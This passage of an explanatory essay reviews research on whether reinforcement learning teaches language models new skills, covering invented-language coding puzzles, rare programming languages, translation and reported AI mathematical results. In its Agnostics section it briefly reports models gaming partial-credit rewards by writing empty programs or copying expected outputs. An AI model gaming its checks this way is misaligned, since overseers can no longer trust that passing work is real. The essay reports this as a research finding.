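*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that making small steps more reliable can amount to a new ability. If a problem takes five independent steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

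To test this, the researchers invented four algebraic systems, with themes such as knitting and Rubik's cubes, and trained models only on single operations. The trained models could solve problems with two to five operations that they had previously failed. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

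They count a problem as beyond a model if it fails 128 times out of 128. They acknowledge that this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The model in their own example succeeds 0.24% of the time, so it has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and falling outside the definition. Everyone agrees that training can take a model from hardly ever solving a problem to solving it regularly, so part of the disagreement is over whether to call that a new skill.

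On easier problems, the evidence favours the sceptics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. Much of the benefit of a short training run came from better formatting, and reasoning improved modestly only with longer training.

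Cai and colleagues got a larger expansion by giving the model help. They ran three rounds of training, each with three steps:

1. The model attempts every problem 256 times, which shows where its ability runs out.
2. It imitates a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems, half of them ones it can barely solve and half just out of reach.
3. GRPO trains it on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones that it can sometimes solve.

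Across five starting models, ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while this method raised it by 9.8. Reward training can't be credited with the whole gain, because another model supplied some of the solutions. The gain is still consistent with how GRPO works, since a few examples can produce a strong training signal on a problem that previously gave none.

### A language invented for the experiment

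Mathematics problems are a poor test of new skills because pretraining data contain so much mathematics. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a set of programming tasks called DELTA that includes a language no model had seen. They based the language on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about a robot factory. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the player builds a network of nodes that accepts some robots and rejects the rest. A "puller" node removes the first piece of tape and uses that piece's colour to determine where the robot goes next. A "painter" node adds a piece to the end of the strip.

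Sun and colleagues turned the game into text and wrote new puzzles for it. In their language, this program accepts any robot whose red and blue tape has a red piece directly followed by a blue one:

```
START start:
    NEXT a
PULLER_RB a:
    [R] b
    [B] a
PULLER_RB b:
    [R] b
    [B] end
END end
```

The robot waits at node `a` until a red piece comes off, then moves to `b`. If the next piece is blue, the robot reaches the end. If the tape runs out first, the program rejects it.

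The syntax was new, but the idea was not entirely new, since the program above is a finite-state machine, a standard topic in computer science courses. The prompt also explained the language and gave an example. However, the model had no practice at solving problems this way.

The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which a program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on 742 of these puzzles and tested it on another 100. Before training, the model solved none of them in 128 attempts per puzzle. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, producing 768 programs.

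The experiment compared three ways of rewarding the model. Rewarding only programs that passed every test produced no improvement, as the GRPO formula predicts when every attempt fails. Rewarding the share of tests passed let the model improve at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of attempts fully correct. The third method started with this partial credit and then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the trained model could solve the whole test set.

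Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long period in which a network seems to learn nothing. Rare successes probably caused the jump. If the success rate had stayed at 0.01% after the warm-up, a step of 768 programs would have had a 7% chance of containing a correct one, and 450 steps would have contained about 35. Each correct program would have received the push of nearly +3.9. As successes become more common, they appear in more groups, and learning speeds up.

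The jump also occurred with the larger Nemotron-14B on the same puzzles, and with the original model on a related family of puzzles called REGEX. In the REGEX run, continuing to train after the model had mastered the puzzles made its performance collapse.

### How unable the model was at first

Zero successes in 128 attempts is weak evidence about a single puzzle, but 12,800 straight failures across the 100 test puzzles suggest an average success rate below about 0.02%. Every program has some tiny probability from the start, so pointing out that correct programs did too is a weak defense of the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing skills.

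The warm-up matters more to this argument than the number of failures. Partial credit gave the model information about which of its wrong programs were closer to being right, which all-or-nothing rewards could not provide. In that sense, the training added something instead of only amplifying what was already there.

Practice on related puzzles could replace the warm-up, depending on the type of puzzle. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on either REGEX puzzles, which involve recognizing patterns of colours, or COMPR puzzles, which treat colours as the digits of a number. The two families were about equally hard and had similar numbers of training examples (560 and 535). The model went on to master HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, but its success rate stayed low after COMPR.

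Two attempts to shorten the flat period had mixed results. Saving successful programs and showing them to the model again made the jump happen sooner, but the model improved more slowly afterwards. Telling the model which tests its program had failed and letting it try again also made the jump happen sooner, but training became less stable. The model often kept its wrong program even after seeing the failed tests, much as reasoning models stuck to familiar answers on altered puzzles.

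On PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the method never produced a program that passed every test. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off. Partial credit helps only if it leads the model close enough to a full solution.

### Transfer to new kinds of problem

Sun and colleagues tested how far new skills carry over with a different task, in which the model writes a program to simulate balls bouncing inside moving shapes. They trained the same Qwen model on 6,000 easy problems of six types, and its success rate on them jumped to about 70% near step 200. The table shows its results on new problems.

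| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy step up | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| Two trained skills combined | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions with perfectly periodic motion | near 0% |

The results on the combined problems are the most encouraging, because the model had almost never solved these problems before training. In one of them, both the container and its contents changed in ways that training had covered only separately.

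Sun and colleagues interpret the failure on periodic motion as an inability to discover a qualitatively new idea, which may be too strong. A program that simulated every collision exactly should need no new idea to handle a ball that bounces back and forth forever. These problems also required answers at many evenly spaced times, so small numerical errors or the unfamiliar format could have caused some of the failures. Still, the training clearly didn't produce a general simulator.

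### Five little-used languages

Manufactoria shows that a model can learn an invented language, but people have little reason to write programs in it. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models on five real languages that make up a small part of public code: Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. Fortran, for example, accounts for 0.07% of the code in a large public collection, compared with 17% for JavaScript.

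The method judges a program only by what it prints for a given input, so one checking system works for any language. Adding a language takes a file of a few lines explaining how to install it and run a program. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each language on 5,369 competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem and no KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of new competition problems that the models solved in one attempt.

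| Language | Qwen3 4B: before, after | Qwen3 8B: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11, 23 | 11, 25 |
| Julia | 10, 22 | 9, 25 |
| R | 10, 15 | 9, 19 |
| OCaml | 1, 7 | 0, 7 |
| Fortran | 0, 15 | 0, 17 |

Fortran shows the effect of repeated practice most clearly. Before training, 0.09% of the 4B model's attempts at the training problems were correct, or 158 programs out of about 172,000. Those few successes were enough to start from, and over the course of training 6.64% of its attempts were correct, or about 11,400 programs. With 32 attempts per problem, a lone success has an advantage of about +5.6, which is higher than with 16.

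For OCaml and Fortran, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also collected faulty programs from the untrained model and asked OpenAI's o3 for general advice on avoiding the mistakes. They included this advice in the training prompts but not in the tests, so the model must have learned what it needed during training.

The model's mistakes also changed. According to an AI judge, the share of OCaml programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with logical flaws rose from 18% to 25%, perhaps because such flaws were easier to detect once the programs had fewer basic errors. This is how programmers improve at an unfamiliar language, which suggests that the model learned more OCaml rather than just becoming more likely to use it.

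Reinforcement learning also beat imitation in the one experiment that compared them. Fine-tuning the 4B model on 1,987 Fortran answers from Claude Sonnet 4 raised its score from 0% to at most 3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15%. But Sonnet solved only 12% of the test problems with extended thinking, so many of the answers the model imitated were probably wrong.

The same training didn't improve two smaller models, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them to solve even once. On MultiPL-E, a set of easier problems with a different format, the 4B model's scores rose by only 3 points in Lua and Julia and 7 in R. Partial credit had been essential for Manufactoria, but here it encouraged models to exploit the reward. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues rewarded programs for running without errors, or for passing only the tests shown in the prompt, models were very likely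 to write empty programs or copy the expected outputs.

*Selective Left-Shift* (2026) shows the limit of this approach with Ballerina, a programming language so rare that the model hardly knew its syntax. Without fine-tuning on examples first, the model used its reinforcement learning compute to rediscover basic syntax instead of improving the logic of its programs.

### Effects outside the training tasks

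Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found that training on one programming language did not reduce performance in others. Results across a wider range of subjects are more mixed. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 public models before and after reinforcement learning on 16 tests of mathematics, programming, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points in other subjects.

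Results varied widely around the average. A model trained only on mathematics gained 5.1 points in that subject and 1.7 in others, while a coding model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other subjects. Developers had used different data and settings for each model, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge questions helped somewhat with mathematics and programming, but did little for other kinds of knowledge questions.

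A model that gets worse at medical questions after training on code may have forgotten something, or may be applying habits that don't suit the subject. Both problems are different from avoiding unusual answers, and accuracy scores can't show whether the model's answers also became more conventional.

### Translating languages the training left out

An experiment with human languages includes a run that starts from a base model, which most of the coding experiments lack. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to translate little-used languages using prompts that contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where available, extracts from a grammar book. The reward measured how closely the characters of a translation matched those of a reference translation. They also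 trained a copy by supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, then tested both.

| Test languages | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varieties of Romansh in the training data | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Five unrelated languages absent from training | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| The same five, with no reference material in the prompt | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

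The five unrelated languages include Kalamang, from Papua, and Wolof, from West Africa. Fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning on languages the model had practised. On unfamiliar languages, fine-tuning halved the base model's score, whereas reinforcement learning raised it by almost half.

In one example, the models had to translate a Kalamang sentence meaning that Rustam wanted to bathe but felt cold. The fine-tuned model wrote that he wanted to wash his hands, while the reinforcement-trained model wrote that he wanted to wash and felt cold.

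Through reinforcement learning, the model learned to use a dictionary and examples but did not learn the languages themselves. The last row of the table shows that, without the reference material, it did no better than before training. Removing the dictionary from both training and testing lowered the Kalamang score by 0.08, while removing the grammar extracts lowered it by less than 0.02.

Some of the difference between the fine-tuned model and the reinforcement-trained model may come from reasoning rather than from the reward. The fine-tuned model learned to produce reference translations, whereas the reinforcement-trained model could reason about the dictionary entries before it answered. A translation score of 0.27 is also still poor. But the base model became better at writing Wolof after reward training, and it should have become worse if such training generally pushed models back towards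 familiar text.

### Reluctance and lack of practice

These results count against the broadest version of the suppression account, which holds that reward training in itself makes models avoid unusual outputs. Reward training took programs in an invented language from almost nonexistent to nearly always correct, because those programs earned the reward.

The shrinking coverage that Yue and colleagues found supports a more careful version of the claim, that reinforcement learning makes unusual answers rarer when a more common answer earns the same reward. The effect may be small in some cases, since the Olmo 3 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. DELTA and *Agnostics* don't contradict this version, because neither measured how many different correct programs a model could write after training.

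The data-gap account fits the coding results well. Models improved when they practiced the skills they lacked, but not when they practiced the wrong kind of puzzle. The pace of learning also supports this account. Earlier experiments restored skills that models apparently still had in 189 updates for random numbers and about 250 questions for following an instruction, whereas learning the HAS puzzles took around 550 steps and more than 400,000 attempted programs.

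Slow learning isn't conclusive, though, because a severely suppressed answer would also take a long time to appear. For Manufactoria, earlier training would have had to suppress programs in a language that didn't exist yet. A general reluctance to write strange-looking code could have that effect, but a lack of practice is the simpler explanation.

These experiments don't test the narrow claim about human feedback, because every reward came from an automatic check. The models in DELTA and *Agnostics* had also been through post-training before the experiments began. If human preferences had already made them reluctant to write unusual programs, the new rewards might have removed that reluctance before anyone could detect it.

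None of these experiments gave the same Manufactoria puzzles and rewards to two copies of one base model, only one of which had been trained on human preferences. That would be a direct test, because the copy trained on preferences should take longer to find its first solutions if human feedback suppresses unusual programs.

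## Deployed systems, from similar answers to new mathematical results

Commercial systems show what the whole development process produces, but they can't replace that test because their makers change many things at once and publish little about those changes. Chatbots from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended questions. In the autumn of 2026, however, AI systems also settled famous mathematical problems, sometimes against experts' expectations.

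### Similar answers from different companies

*Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers to each open-ended query from each of 25 models. For each query, it took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinctive way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model. They came from about 8 models on average, and from more than 10 for some queries. Different models sometimes used the same wording and sometimes expressed the same idea in different words.

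If the 25 models had been interchangeable, a group of 50 answers would have come from about 22 of them on average. The models therefore overlapped a good deal, but less than the title suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who disputed *Artificial Hivemind*'s conclusion about prompting, also dispute its best-known example, the claim that models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two clusters. They labelled each answer by what it compared time to and grouped the answers in several other ways, and none of these analyses supported the two-cluster description.

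They also object to the original study's baseline, which was the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a cover letter, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt, but some remains unexplained, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

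The count of 8 models largely avoids this objection, because it compares only answers to the same query. But it has no human baseline. If 25 people each wrote 50 metaphors about time, some of their metaphors would also match. The study also dates from October 2025, so it can't show how similar the models of late 2026 are.

Typicality bias could explain some of the similarity between companies' models, if their raters have similar tastes. But the companies also pretrain on much of the same web text, and many models learn from text that other models generated. Testing the companies' base models on the same queries would help distinguish these explanations. If the base models' answers were already as similar as the finished chatbots' answers, post-training could not be the main cause.

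When asked for random numbers, GPT-4o and the other model families mostly favoured different numbers, so a model can be repetitive without resembling its competitors. Shared human tastes don't easily explain these differences, but chance during training or differences between the companies' data might.

### Fewer algorithms than human programmers use

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared models with people instead of with other models. They use "generative monoculture" to mean that some feature, such as the choice of algorithm, varies less in a model's outputs than in the human work it probably learned from.

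For code, they chose 100 easy problems from the competition site Codeforces and sampled 20 correct human solutions to each. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet write at least 20 solutions per problem, then identified the algorithms in each program. To measure the similarity of two programs, they divided the number of algorithms that both used by the number that either used. For example, if one program used sorting and binary search and the other used sorting and recursion, their similarity would be 1/3.

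GPT-4's correct solutions covered a narrower range of algorithms than the human solutions did. The models also favoured correct and efficient code, so some of the narrowing was an improvement. Gaps in the training data don't explain the rest very well, because the human solutions were on the web and the models had probably learned from them.

However, the 20 human solutions could have come from 20 different people, whereas each set of AI solutions came from one model. One programmer solving the same problem 20 times would probably also reuse a favourite method. The comparison is therefore more relevant to what happens when many programmers rely on one model than to whether a model is less inventive than a person. Wu and colleagues worry that the same security flaws could then appear at many companies. Skobelev and colleagues also found that some small models repeated themselves less than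 human programmers did.

The book reviews showed a bigger difference. Wu and colleagues took ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books and used software to classify each as negative (0) or positive (1). The books' average scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. When Llama-2-chat, an early Meta chatbot, reviewed the same books, most averages were above 0.85.

Wu and colleagues suspect that human feedback taught models to be positive, and that this carried over to reviews of books that many readers disliked. For reviews, they could compare Llama-2-chat with its base model. They also suggest that RLHF narrowed the choice of algorithms in code, but this is a conjecture. The open models couldn't solve the coding problems, so the researchers couldn't make the same comparison.

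### Results that experts did not expect

AI systems can find new algorithms even if they prefer standard ones on easy problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying square matrices (tables of numbers) that needs fewer operations than any previously known method.

The usual method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains how OpenAI's system settled the question. A method from October lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, and a second proof, released on November 24, showed that no method can do better. For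 matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 means about a billion operations, while an exponent of 2 would mean 100 million.

The second proof is by contradiction. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate argument shows that these networks can't be compressed below a certain limit, so no such algorithm exists. Earlier lower bounds had established only that the number of multiplications must be at least a constant multiple of n², which left an exponent of 2 possible.

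On the same day, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture was that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of a polytope, which is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The simplex method, a common way to solve optimization problems, moves along the edges of a polytope.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts recalls that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way, so the answer wasn't a clear break with expert opinion. The construction is more impressive than the answer. It shows that the paths can remain long even with shortcuts across some of the shape's higher-dimensional faces. Huiberts also reports an AI's estimate that the smallest shape the construction produces has 10^(10^19) dimensions. No search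 through individual examples could have reached a shape that large, so the system needed a general argument.

Other results confirmed existing conjectures. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, notes that the release settled the problems from both open online collaborations he had run, the Hirsch problem and the sunflower conjecture. The sunflower conjecture, which is about patterns of overlap in large collections of sets, turned out to be true. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, Anthropic and OpenAI also released proofs within hours of each other that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979.

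A system that always gave the expected answer could have been right about VP and VNP but not about matrix multiplication, and one that simply preferred surprising answers would have had the opposite problem. To get both right, a system has to base its answers on the mathematics, whether or not most people expect the result.

### How new the ideas are

A surprising result can come from familiar methods. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. One paper proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis (RH), which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The number theorist Frank Calegari described the result as something "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

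Yet Leech and colleagues quote one assessment of the proof's originality as "nothing much". The proof introduces a new sieve, a tool for sifting numbers by their factors, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The achievement seems to be more a successful combination of known ideas than an entirely new approach.

The solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers departed further from the usual approach. The problem asks whether an algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole-number solutions. The version for fractions stayed open because no one could find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions. OpenAI's proof does not need such a definition. This is fairly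 good evidence that a post-trained system can abandon a standard strategy, although mathematicians may have considered similar ways around the obstacle.

Mathematicians have been more definite about how important the results are than about how new the ideas are. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a person who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson does refer to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. But he wrote this three days after the release, while arguing that people should try to understand the proofs, so it isn't a paper-by-paper assessment.

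The October result on matrix multiplication gives some idea of how far a new argument was from existing knowledge. It used Strassen's own theory of how the computation needed for such operations grows. According to Maier, within weeks Rafael Pass had found an independent proof and other researchers had extended the result to further number systems. On October 27, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presented an explicit version. Specialists could evidently understand and rework the idea quickly, even though none of them had found it first.

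Recent records for elliptic curves depended even less on new ideas. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude found curves with ranks of 30 and 31. The previous advance had taken people 18 years, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude broke the record in days. Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) credits the current record, a rank of at least 32, to Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li. But the AI-assisted searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine. AI made an existing method much more productive, but that is little evidence of whether it avoids unusual ideas.

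### What OpenAI has not published

In the October project, OpenAI gave its system about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them, or about 9%. The company counts 63% of these as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the results as counterexamples, which show that a general statement is false.

Most of these results don't seem to have needed enormous numbers of attempts. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis was an exception and probably took much more.

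But OpenAI published prompts and condensed summaries of the system's attempts for only ten of the proofs. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the company hasn't disclosed the computing time, the instructions or the amount of human guidance for the Hirsch disproof. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the system tried an unusual idea, or how many conventional ones it tried first.

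It is also unclear what human feedback contributed, because OpenAI hasn't published the training recipe or tested the system's base model on the same problems. Human feedback might have made the system slightly less likely to try unusual approaches, while other training more than made up for it. It might also have helped, for example by teaching the system to stick to the question and write proofs that people could follow.

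### Uniform in conversation and original in proof

A model's answers can be both uniform and original. Researchers measure uniformity by comparing a model's answers with each other or with those of other models, while mathematicians judge originality by comparing a proof with what people already knew. If a system gave the same proof about matrix multiplication every time, it would be as uniform as a chatbot that always picks 42, but the proof would still have been new when it first appeared. Likewise, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems reached the same conclusion about VP and VNP within hours of each other, and that conclusion was new to mathematics.

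A familiar answer is also more likely to succeed in conversation than on an open mathematical problem. If a chatbot compares time to a river, the metaphor is acceptable, and raters may even prefer it. But a famous problem usually remains open because the familiar approaches have failed, so repeating one of them does not solve it. Similarly, in experiments with automatic checks, reward training made very unusual programs common because only those programs passed the tests.

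A system that can check its work also has more chances to use an unlikely idea. If a model seldom tries an approach, a user who asks once will rarely see it, but a system that makes many attempts will probably try it at some point and can keep it if it works. The same model can therefore give a user a conventional answer and produce an original proof for a mathematician, without any change in how often it tries unusual approaches.

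This only works if there is a way to recognize success. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, can do that for mathematics, but no comparable program can check whether a metaphor is fresh. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

The mathematical results make the most extreme version of the suppression account hard to believe. If training had reduced every unusual idea to a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴, as the theory allows, no practical amount of computing would have found one. The results don't rule out milder suppression. Suppression could also affect conversation more than mathematics, since rewarding answers to one kind of prompt need not change answers to another.

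The two sides' evidence also comes from different models. *Artificial Hivemind* tested models from 2025 or earlier, while OpenAI's October proofs came from an internal model that it had not released. If asked for a metaphor about time, that model might well give the same one as other companies' models.
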